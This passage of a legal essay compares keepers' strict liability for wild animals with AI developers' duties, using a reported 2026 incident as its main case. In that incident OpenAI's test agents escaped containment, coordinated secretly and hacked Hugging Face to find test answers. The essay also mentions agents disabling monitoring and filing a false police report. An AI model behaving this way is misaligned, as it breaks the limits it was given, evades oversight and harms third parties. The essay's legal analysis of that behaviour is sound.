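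The House of Lords held the mill owners liable, adopting a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below. Someone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", and he is liable for the natural consequences if it gets out. Blackburn drew the rule partly from old cases about straying cattle and applied it to "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches". He allowed an excuse if the escape was the claimant's own fault, and perhaps if it was an act of God. Lord Cairns, in the House of Lords, confined his reasoning to what he called a non-natural use of land. If rain had collected on the site and drained into the mine by itself, the neighbour would have had no claim.

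New York's highest court took the opposite view in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). A steam boiler at a paper mill had exploded and flown through several of Harvey Losee's buildings. The court held that the people who ran the boiler were not liable unless they had been negligent. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, a reply to critics of his book of that name, Keating (2025) writes that the neighbour's compensation in New York was the freedom to run a dangerous boiler of his own, whereas in England it was money. That freedom was presumably of little use to Losee, who had already suffered the damage. Keating also points out that the New York approach encourages everyone to create more risk, while *Rylands* tends to reduce it.

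The House of Lords narrowed *Rylands* in *Cambridge Water Co v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). A tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent over many years. The solvent seeped underground to a borehole more than a mile away and made its water unfit for public supply. The water company lost because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage at the time of the spills. Taking care is still no defence under *Rylands*, but the defendant is liable only for types of damage that were reasonably foreseeable.

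In *Cambridge Water*, the solvent was deep in the ground by the time anyone understood the danger, and the tannery could not get it back. Lord Goff would not make the tannery strictly liable for what continued to seep out. This brings *Rylands* closer to the rule for dogs, whose owners are strictly liable only for a danger they have some reason to expect. The rules still differ, because a dog's owner usually has to know that the particular dog is dangerous.

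### A ban, a guarantee or a price

A comment to section 23 of the Restatement (Third) accepts that keeping a dangerous animal may be "itself proper" but still makes the owner strictly liable. One can instead read *May v Burdett* as a ban on keeping such animals. The Supreme Court of California took up its language in 1955, when it said that the claim concerned "the keeping him at all" and not the manner of keeping. On that reading, every zoo would be wronging the people who live nearby, even if no animal ever got out.

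Simons offers a better explanation for the emphasis on keeping the animal. A court can usually decide whether a cage was strong enough, but it has much more trouble deciding whether anyone should own a tiger. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide that, and an owner who must pay for every injury has a reason to consider himself whether the tiger is worth keeping.

Suppose a zoo that keeps a tiger could spend £30,000 a year on a second fence that would prevent an average of £20,000 a year in injuries to neighbours. Negligence law probably doesn't require the fence, since it costs more than the harm it would prevent. Strict liability doesn't make the fence worth building either, because compensating the neighbours is cheaper. But if the tiger brings in £10,000 a year after its other costs, a zoo that has to pay for the injuries will lose money and may decide to keep a different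 animal. Under negligence law alone, it would keep the tiger, because the neighbours would bear the cost of the injuries.

The language of the English cases often suggests a guarantee. Blackburn wrote of keeping the thing in at one's peril, and Scott of an absolute duty. ICLR's *Always keep a-hold of Nurse* discusses a case in which a circus lion hurt a child who had wandered into its enclosure, and describes the circus's liability as resting on a duty to "keep the beast so confined as to be incapable of injuring her". On this reading, a keeper who fails to confine the animal in this way breaches the duty, however hard he tried.

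Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, defends this view of strict liability in general. He takes an example from Keating, in which Coast Guard sailors on shore leave get drunk and do damage. Keating thinks the Coast Guard only has to pay for the damage. Papayannis argues that it had a duty to ensure that the sailors behaved, and breached it even if it could not have done any better. He rejects the objection that such a duty may be impossible to fulfil. No driver can concentrate perfectly for a lifetime, but a driver whose attention lapses has still breached a duty to the person he hits.

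Papayannis draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that people can have duties they are unable to perform. Gardner also thought that the reasons for a duty still apply after someone fails to perform it. If the zoo had good reason not to let its tiger hurt the neighbour, it now has the same reason to do the next best thing, which is to repair the harm as far as money can. This explains why compensation goes to the person who was hurt rather than to a general fund for accident victims.

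With animals, impossibility is less of a problem than Papayannis allows. Nobody has to keep a tiger, so anyone can be certain of performing the duty by not having one. But the guarantee gives very little guidance to somebody who does keep one. The keeper cannot tell from it how thick the bars should be, and breaches the duty if the tiger gets out and hurts somebody, however thick the bars are.

The sleeping bear is a more serious problem for the view that keepers guarantee containment. The bear escaped, and the motorist would not have hit it if it had stayed in, but its owner is not strictly liable. An owner who leads his tame bear down the road is strictly liable only if it attacks someone, and nobody suggests that he breached a duty by taking it out. If these keepers guarantee anything, it is that the animal will not hurt people in the way that makes such animals dangerous. Restraint is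 usually the best way to prevent that harm, but the keepers do not owe restraint itself.

On a third reading, strict liability allows a person to keep a dangerous animal on the condition that they pay for any harm it does. The usual model is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), from the Supreme Court of Minnesota. During a violent storm, the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The court thought that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay. Simons describes this as an incomplete privilege, meaning that the shipowner was entitled to use the dock to save the ship but had to compensate the dock's owner for the damage.

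Simons also explains why *Vincent* is an awkward model for accidents. Even in hindsight, nobody would want the crew to have cast off. But when a dog bites a stranger, everybody wishes the owner had taken a different walk, even if the owner had no reason to at the time. The shipowner was also privileged to do the very thing that damaged the dock, whereas a zoo is at most privileged to keep a tiger, and certainly not to let it maul a neighbour.

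Keating tries to find a position between treating strict liability as a guarantee against harm and treating it as a price for causing harm. *Strict Liability Wrongs* (Keating 2014) identifies the wrong as "harming-without-repairing", so a zoo whose animal harms a neighbour wrongs her only if it refuses to compensate her. According to Sandy Steel's discussion of Keating's book, the duty to compensate is conditional and rests on fairness, because people who benefit from an activity should also bear its burdens.

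Papayannis objects that this view makes injuring someone like eating in a restaurant, where a customer does nothing wrong as long as he pays. He also finds it odd to call the payment a repair if there was no wrong to put right. And he asks why people should have a right not to be injured by a cyclist, but only a right to payment when a company that blasts rock injures them. Driving, blasting and making cement are all lawful, he says, but it does not follow that injuring people in the process is acceptable.

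Keating denies that the damages he describes are a price. In his view, strict liability takes the injury more seriously than negligence does, since under negligence the victim of a careful defendant gets nothing. This fairly answers the charge that he treats injuries too lightly, but it does not show why the zoo's payment is a repair if the zoo did nothing wrong before the payment was due.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2016), in *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability*, argue that there are two kinds of strict liability. Many torts, including battery and negligence, are real wrongs that the law defines strictly, so that good intentions are no excuse. Liability without any wrongdoing exists only in the narrow field of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The Restatement (Third) puts wild animals in the same chapter as blasting. If wild animals belong there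 for the same reasons, a zoo can owe damages to a neighbour injured by its animal without having wronged her.

These disagreements make no difference to a zoo deciding whether to build a second fence, because it pays the same damages whether the court calls them a remedy for a wrong or a fair share of the costs. The disagreements should matter when someone asks for something other than compensation.

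### Injunctions, punitive damages and licences

Section 2 of the *Animals Act 1971* makes a tiger's keeper liable only for damage, so it does not entitle neighbours to an injunction to have the tiger removed before it hurts anyone. If keeping the tiger wronged them, they should be able to get one. To get one, a neighbour will usually need another ground, such as nuisance, and will generally have to show that harm is likely to happen soon. They might be able to show this if the cage is weak, but probably not if it is strong.

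Injunctions are less help in choosing between a guarantee and a price. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dust and vibration from a cement plant damaged nearby properties in New York. The state's highest court allowed the plant, which had cost more than $45 million, to avoid an injunction by paying permanent damages, which the trial court had put at $185,000. Keating and Papayannis both discuss the case, and it fits either theory. Keating can say that the plant would have done wrong only by not paying, while Papayannis can hold that it was wronging its neighbours all along, because a court may refuse an injunction for practical reasons even when there is a duty.

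Punitive damages, which American courts award to punish malicious or reckless conduct, also count against reading strict liability as a ban on keeping dangerous animals. A zoo knows that it keeps tigers, so if keeping them were the wrong, every mauling would result from a deliberate wrong. Yet strict liability alone does not justify punitive damages. A keeper who opens the cage to frighten his guests may well have to pay them, but that is because of how he behaved with the tiger. Punitive damages do not show whether strict liability is a guarantee or a price, since there is no reason to punish someone who breaks a guarantee despite doing his best.

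The duty to restrain is most explicit in licensing laws. Under Britain's *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, nobody may keep a listed animal without a licence from the local council, subject to some exemptions. The council must be satisfied that the applicant is suitable, that granting the licence is not against the public interest, and that the animal's accommodation will prevent it from escaping. According to Eden District Council's *Dangerous wild animals*, the list includes ostriches and wild boar, keeping a listed animal without a licence is an offence, and the council may seize and destroy an unlicensed animal.

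A licence holder must also have insurance against liability for any damage the animal causes. Parliament evidently thought that a proper cage and insurance were both necessary. The duty to build the cage comes from the licensing scheme, which does not necessarily allow a neighbour to sue to enforce it.

Some places ban keeping dangerous animals. According to Illinois Courts, Illinois prohibits possession of lions, tigers, bears, wolves and several other animals, and an owner's attempt to domesticate them is no defence. A legislature would hardly need such a statute if strict liability already made it unlawful to keep a tiger.

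Tort law can also require keepers to restrain their animals, since a keeper who is liable under section 2 may also owe a duty of care in negligence. Mulheron could find no English case under the modern law in which a claimant hurt by an animal lost because there was no such duty. The earlier law had one large exception. In *Searle v. Wallbank* (1947), where a cyclist hit a horse that had wandered through a defective fence, the House of Lords held that the horse's owner had no duty to keep ordinary domestic animals off the road. Parliament abolished that rule in the same Act that made keepers strictly liable. The section abolishing it uses the phrase "duty to take care", while section 2 provides only that the keeper "is liable".

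Under the duty of care, a keeper must take specific and achievable precautions. In *Draper v. Hodder*, seven Jack Russell terriers ran next door and bit a small child more than a hundred times. The owner was negligent because he knew they roamed as a pack and could reasonably have fenced his property to keep them in. In *McKenny v. Foster*, by contrast, a farmer took a cow's calf away to wean it and put the cow in a field with a high gate and a cattle grid. She climbed the gate, jumped the twelve-foot grid and got onto the road, where a car hit her and a passenger died. The farmer was not negligent, because the cow had never reacted badly to losing a calf before and nobody could have foreseen that she would get out.

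Strict liability is therefore best understood as a privilege to keep the animal, with an obligation to pay if it hurts someone in the way that makes it dangerous. This is consistent with Papayannis's point that the neighbour has a real complaint when the tiger mauls her, and that the zoo should not treat her injuries as something it has bought. But her complaint does not establish what the zoo should have done to restrain the tiger. That depends on the law of negligence or the terms of the zoo's licence, and a zoo that has complied with both may still owe her substantial damages.

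## Do AI developers owe others a duty of care to control their AI agents?

An American company does not need a licence to train an AI agent that can break into computers, whereas most people in Britain need one from their local council to keep a tiger. If the company has a legal duty to restrain its agent, that duty will mostly have to come from tort law, and negligence is the obvious candidate.

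Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing law, because it governs any activity that foreseeably puts other people at risk of injury. A developer creates such a risk by training and running the agent. Under sections 7 and 39 of the Restatement (Third), creating a risk of physical harm is normally enough to establish a duty, so the developer does not also have to be a custodian, like a hospital or a parole officer.

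Many legal scholars would prefer a basis other than negligence, such as products liability, which makes sellers answerable for defective products. Ramakrishnan objects that products liability is too narrow. It depends on a commercial sale or distribution, but a developer can do a lot of damage before it has any customers, by running a dangerous model inside the firm or storing one so carelessly that somebody steals it. Negligence covers both cases, because the test is whether the developer took reasonable care. Products liability might not apply even after a sale, since no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

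Another proposal would treat the developer like an employer, who has to pay for torts that employees commit at work. A court would then have to decide whether the AI model had been careless. Ramakrishnan imagines a user whose conversation with one chatbot suggests that she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different chatbot on the same company's website about tall buildings near her, and it answers. The second chatbot is hard to call negligent because it had no access to the first conversation. But the company had both conversations, and the main question is whether it should have connected them.

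Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should judge the developer's conduct rather than the model's, and he seems right. Calling a model careless whenever it makes more mistakes than a human professional would not help much. That test might work for medical diagnosis at first, but once nearly every competent doctor relies on the same model, a court would be comparing the model with itself. For a household assistant that accidentally burns the house down, there may be no sensible human comparison.

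### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. One was a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

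Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were stuck on a difficult test and went looking for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

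Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on the message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board in one week, although each was running in a separate test environment. California alleges that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

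An injured person suing for negligence could use OpenAI's own account as evidence of carelessness. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know about the board or understand what it meant, and the company resumed testing. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs should have prompted a faster response.

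The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so OpenAI could not easily defend itself by proving that the employees who knew were not in charge. In this respect it was in a weaker position than Louie Brock's parole officer, who would have had to telephone Brock's girlfriend to learn that Brock was drinking.

OpenAI also had software that monitored the reasoning its models write as they work. It was using it on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If somebody had then stopped the test, the break-in would probably not have happened, which is what a claimant has to prove under the "but for" test.

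That estimate is for the system OpenAI was using in late August, after its staff had spent weeks studying the incident, but a court would want to know what the monitors available in early July would have caught. Even so, OpenAI would have to explain why it monitored employees' coding assistants but not agents that were practising break-ins.

OpenAI would have a better explanation for omitting some other safeguards. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. But the company had reduced safeguards in the tests to find out what the models could do, and adding all the usual protections might have defeated that purpose. Monitoring would have interfered much less, since a model can show its full abilities while somebody watches.

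### What developers can now foresee

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which suggests that people learned something new from it.

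Both descriptions may be partly right. OpenAI may well not have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves on a message board. But a negligence claimant does not usually have to prove that the defendant could foresee the exact sequence of events, only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The models were being tested on breaking into software because they might be good at it. The risk that one of them would break into the wrong software was not remote, particularly after staff had seen agents reach the internet in May.

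Any developer that runs a similar test now will find it much harder to claim that it was surprised by the result. Four advocacy groups list several later reports in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that AI agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. They also allege that another agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

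These are allegations based on press reports, and the groups have an interest in making the list sound alarming. But a careful developer would investigate even unproved reports like these. The Philadelphia report does not involve hacking, so a developer who knew of it could foresee that an agent with ordinary internet access might harm someone without escaping confinement.

In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Developers might cite this in their defence, since negligence law does not require guarantees. The report also gives them a reason not to rely on the test environment alone. If a developer cannot make a test reasonably safe, reasonable care may require it to postpone the test or use a less capable model.

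OpenAI has since required monitoring of tests in which models at or above a certain capability level use software tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. American courts generally do not allow a claimant to use later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage repairs. OpenAI's new rules may still influence what courts expect of other developers, who can no longer easily argue that nobody monitors agents this closely.

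### Can a developer blame the agent?

OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". A developer might try to use that description as a defence, arguing that the agent made its own decision and the developer did not cause the harm. The Home Office made much the same argument about the young offenders on Brownsea Island.

As Ramakrishnan notes, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which the legislature passed in 2025, prohibits defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. If an agent hacks a hospital and a patient dies, the agent's developer cannot defend against the family's claim by saying that the agent acted by itself.

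The section removes a defence but does not create a duty, so the family would still have to prove every element of negligence. The developer could argue that it took every sensible precaution, or that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to do anything like what it did.

Section 1714.46 probably changes less than it appears to. Lord Reid had already explained in *Dorset Yacht* that another person's decision does not break the chain of causation if it was very likely to follow from the defendant's carelessness. On that approach, a developer who carelessly let a hacking agent loose would have had trouble blaming the agent even without the statute. The statute helps claimants more when the agent's behaviour was possible but not especially likely. It also removes the need to argue about whether software can make a free choice.

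### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He did not sue for negligence.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports California Attorney General Bonta's theory that OpenAI is a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Bonta argues that people who use or rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about how carefully it was testing its models.

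The deception claim looks more straightforward than the nuisance claim. If OpenAI said that it supervised its tests constantly, a court can check whether it did. Public nuisance is easiest to recognise when somebody blocks a road or pollutes a river that everybody uses. Hugging Face's servers are private, and OpenAI may argue that a risk to many private computer systems is not an interference with a shared right. California can reply that the internet is as much a shared resource as a road. That argument is reasonable, but its success depends on how far a court will extend the comparison.

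Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the state's investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might reach a much larger total by counting misleading statements instead, but the orders are still likely to matter more than the penalties.

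They would also let California make OpenAI change its practices before anything worse happens, which a negligence claimant normally cannot do. The claim belongs to the state on behalf of the public, so the case could continue even if Hugging Face forgave OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. The two sides also disagree about how the company found out. California says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own security alert led it to discover the connection and it then notified Hugging Face.

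No court had ruled on the allegations by late November. Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", in a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Florida had already sued the company over ChatGPT in June, and its ten counts include two for negligence and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

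Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's reports, including one in October about agents that had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of being sued may discourage developers from investigating their models, because investigating and publishing the findings gives future claimants evidence of what the developer knew. Justice Mosk's rule for therapists in *Tarasoff* had a similar drawback, since a therapist could avoid the duty by not predicting violence.

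Making developers liable for what they should have known reduces this problem, because ignorance is then not a complete defence. But a claimant still has to find out what a reasonable investigation would have revealed. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents in which it lost control. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law is not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check, before anyone is injured, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

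### The parrot that gave stock tips

Hugging Face might find it surprisingly hard to sue OpenAI for negligence. The agents ran code on its servers and took some of its data, and it presumably had to pay people to investigate and repair the damage. But nobody was physically hurt. Unless a court treats the intrusion as damage to Hugging Face's property, its losses are purely economic, and negligence law usually does not require people to take care not to cause strangers such losses.

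The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which an accounting firm carelessly audited a company's books. A lender relied on the audit, gave the company credit and lost money. New York's highest court held that the lender could not recover for the accountants' negligence because it had no special relationship with them. Courts have long worried that, without such a rule, one careless statement could make someone liable for enormous sums to people they had never heard of.

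Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One of his parrots escapes and starts saying things about the stock market that sound intelligent. Somebody buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money. The trader is not liable, even if he could have foreseen that the escape would lead to this.

He then imagines that a developer carelessly releases an AI agent, a user tells it to keep an online business profitable, and it does so by defrauding somebody. Most people would think the victim should be able to sue the developer, but under the usual rules the developer is in the same position as the parrot's owner. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversations may also have no negligence claim for emotional distress, because the law recognises a duty to avoid causing it only in narrow circumstances.

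Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill these gaps by borrowing from criminal law and from the law of intentional torts, such as fraud and battery. Developers would have a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things those laws would prohibit if the agents were legal persons. He mostly writes about releasing agents, but he treats a developer that loses control of a fraudulent model the same way. The duty he proposes should therefore cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though OpenAI never released them.

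One objection is that fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an AI agent may not have intentions. Ramakrishnan replies that an agent able to pursue ends in service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. His proposal does not depend heavily on this reply, because a court would only have to decide whether the agent's conduct would be fraud if a person with the required state of mind had done it, not what the agent was thinking.

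The fear of unlimited liability is a stronger objection. An agent that shut down a payment network for a day could cost millions of people money. Ramakrishnan's proposal would partly address this, because the laws he borrows from already limit who can sue. For example, a fraud victim can usually sue, but a shopkeeper who loses a sale because the victim has less to spend cannot. If courts adopted those limits along with the prohibitions, Hugging Face might recover damages from OpenAI, but most people who could not use Hugging Face's website for an afternoon would not.

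The proposal also rightly imposes no liability on the parrot's owner. Giving a foolish stock tip in ordinary conversation would not be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, so the developer of an AI agent that gave one would be no more liable under this proposal than the accountants in *Ultramares*. But it would be odd for a fraud victim to lose her claim because the company had replaced its salesman with software.

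### Why reasonable care may not mean confinement

If a court holds that a developer owes a duty of care to the people its agent might harm, the developer must take reasonable precautions. These may or may not include confining the agent.

Lawyers often explain reasonable precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if he omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*. Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so it is more useful to compare *B* with the amount by which the precaution reduces *P* × *L*.

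Suppose a developer wants to test an agent that, without precautions, has a 5% chance of escaping and causing $100 million of damage to other people's property. The developer could isolate the agent completely, or monitor it and shut it down at the first sign of trouble.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of escape | Expected damage | Cost plus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
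| Monitoring | $0.2 million | 1.5% | $1.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Isolation | $2 million | 1% | $1 million | $3 million |

Compared with doing nothing, isolation costs $2 million and prevents an average of $4 million in damage, so a developer that takes no precautions is careless. If its agent escapes, an injured person can point out that either monitoring or isolation would more likely than not have prevented the escape, because monitoring would have prevented 70% of such escapes and isolation 80%.

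But a developer that monitors its agent has probably done enough. Isolating the agent instead would cost $1.8 million more and reduce the expected damage by only $0.5 million. Adding isolation to the monitoring would not be worthwhile either, because it would cost $2 million and prevent at most $1.5 million of expected damage.

The answer depends heavily on how much damage an escape would cause. If the percentages stayed the same, isolation would be the better choice when an escape would cause more than $360 million in damage. At $1 billion, spending the extra $1.8 million on isolation would prevent an average of $5 million in damage, and a developer that relied on monitoring would be careless. A duty to confine is therefore easiest to justify for the agents that could do the most harm.

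Developers do not have such precise percentages in practice, and juries rarely do this arithmetic. A developer may also be badly wrong about how well its monitoring works, particularly if its agents can switch the monitoring off. A court can still use the comparison to ask what other precautions were available and what each would have cost.

Some precautions would not limit the agent's movements. After the break-in, OpenAI expanded the part of its training that rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. A developer could also remove impossible tasks from the test. For models that the public can use, Ramakrishnan suggests that checking customers' identities may sometimes prevent more misuse than training a model to refuse suspicious requests. A developer can take any of these precautions by changing its own conduct, just as the radio station in *Weirum* could have changed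 its contest to give the prize to the tenth caller.

A developer cannot avoid this comparison by showing that its competitors take no more care than it does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held that a whole industry may be careless. Pusateri's remark that every major lab faces the same problem would therefore be a weak defence to negligence, though it might help OpenAI show that the problem is hard to solve.

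The injured person may still have trouble finding out what precautions the developer took. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer that the developer was careless from the agent's behaviour alone if the agent had clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Under a stricter version of his rule, the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

This would make claims cheaper and easier to bring, but a malfunction can be weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose that nine developers in ten monitor their agents, as in the example, and the tenth does nothing. Careful developers' agents would then account for nearly three-quarters of all escapes, because there are many more careful developers. The better reason for Ramakrishnan's rule is that the developer, not the injured person, has the records. His milder version seems sufficient, since a developer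 that monitored its agent properly can use its records to show that in court.

If the jury believes those records, the developer wins because it took reasonable care, and the people whose property the agent damaged must bear the $100 million loss themselves.

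## Should AI developers be strictly liable, like keepers of wild animals?

If a zoo's tiger had caused the same $100 million loss as the developer's agent, the zoo would have had to pay it however good its records were. Several legal scholars want a similar rule for AI. Some compare an AI agent to an animal, while others compare building one to blasting, which also carries strict liability.

### Wolves and Chihuahuas

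Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, looked for something familiar that judges could compare with AI, since he did not expect Congress to legislate. He considered corporations, employees, children and prisoners as well as animals. In his example, a pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens, and its owner has to pay, but might not if the animal were a Chihuahua with no history of violence. Scherer suggested treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wolves, and treating systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record like Chihuahuas. He returned to the subject in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018).

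AI agents resemble wild animals in that they may escape on their own, whereas most dangerous property stays where its owner puts it. Nobody told the agents in the July 2026 break-in to leave their test environments. An escaped agent can also reach many more people than an escaped animal. A tiger's keeper can usually identify the streets where people are in danger, but an agent with an internet connection can damage a computer on another continent.

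The analogy to wild animals works less well for dangerous tendencies. The strict rule assumes that people know how a species behaves, and a tiger born this year will behave much like earlier tigers. A new AI model, however, may be able to break into systems that the previous version could not. The danger also depends on the agent's tools and instructions, so a coding assistant may become much more dangerous when someone connects it to the internet. A proven safety record doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the version that was in use at the time.

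The rule for domestic animals might fit better, since it depends on what the owner knows or should know about a particular dog, and developers often learn similar things about a model from their own tests. But a rule that depends on knowledge gives developers some reason to test less.

Developers seem to take on danger even more voluntarily than zoos do. No law requires a company to build an AI agent, and a company that trains one helps form its tendencies, whereas a zoo only acquires its tiger. The main difference is that hardly anyone else would be worse off if every private owner gave up his tiger, but many people would lose something if developers gave up models that help doctors diagnose illnesses.

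Confinement is harder to compare. People know how to build a cage that will hold a tiger, so a careful keeper will seldom have to pay. Developers have no equally reliable way to confine their most capable agents, so strict liability would cost them more. But an agent is easier to stop than an escaped tiger, because it needs computers to run on and whoever controls them can usually switch it off.

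*Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) considers what might happen when nobody is left to switch a machine off. It compares abandoned machines with the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Florida Everglades. A single snake might have died without finding a mate, but the pythons bred, and the numbers of raccoons and opossums there have fallen by 99%. Florida now pays hunters to kill pythons. It has nobody to sue for the damage, and even a rich defendant might be unable to pay for it.

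The article is about machines with bodies, such as a self-driving taxi that keeps collecting fares and paying for its own electricity after its owner has abandoned it. If the taxi runs someone over, strict liability will not help the victim unless she can find an owner with money. Stone and Stone therefore propose raising money in advance for bounties and repairs. They also discuss kill switches and licences for people who possess high-risk machines.

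The comparison between pythons and driverless taxis is imperfect, partly because only pythons can so far reproduce without human help. A machine that can get itself repaired may also outlast everyone who might have been responsible for it, whereas a python eventually dies.

### The two parts of section 20

A court can impose strict liability without deciding that software is an animal, because section 20 of the Restatement (Third) also imposes it for physical harm caused by an abnormally dangerous activity. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving fails the second because so many people do it.

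Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who favours strict liability, thinks that training and deploying the most advanced models are clearly not activities in common usage, at least for now, because they require enormous computing power. He sees the main question as whether these activities are dangerous enough for strict liability. The answer is likely to differ between training, internal testing and public release.

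Training is uncommon, since few companies can afford it at the frontier, but a claimant would also have to show that it carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when the developer takes sensible precautions. That would be difficult for most training runs, because much of the work consists of adjusting numbers in a data centre, and the developer can often keep the model off the internet during training. The risk is greater if the model learns by acting with real tools, or if somebody might steal it.

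The case for calling internal tests abnormally dangerous is stronger, particularly when a developer removes some of the usual safeguards to measure how well an agent can break into computers. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls OpenAI's July tests a perfect example. ("Ultrahazardous" is another term for abnormally dangerous.) But section 20 is about the risk that remains even with reasonable care, and Porcaro also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, the break-in shows what can happen without that care.

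It would be much better evidence if an AI escaped from a test that the developer had isolated and monitored as well as anyone knew how. The remaining risk could be highly significant even if it were unlikely to cause harm, as with a 1% chance of shutting down several hospitals.

Even then, section 20 covers only physical harm. Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks they might extend the doctrine, especially when a hack has physical effects. A patient injured because an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers would therefore have a much better claim than Hugging Face.

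Publicly releasing a model is the hardest activity to fit within the test. According to Ramakrishnan, courts have generally refused to apply this doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. He quotes a comment to section 20 that guns are dangerous because people use them improperly, not because shops sell them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers for customers is less like a gun shop, because it still operates the model.

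But that developer may not meet the second part of the test, which requires the activity to be uncommon. A court might decide that the relevant activity is running AI agents, which may soon be as ordinary as driving, rather than training the models behind them. Piped gas is common even though few companies operate gas networks. Ramakrishnan also expects more developers, including foreign ones, to build models with highly dangerous abilities. Oddly, section 20 can stop imposing strict liability for an activity because more people do it.

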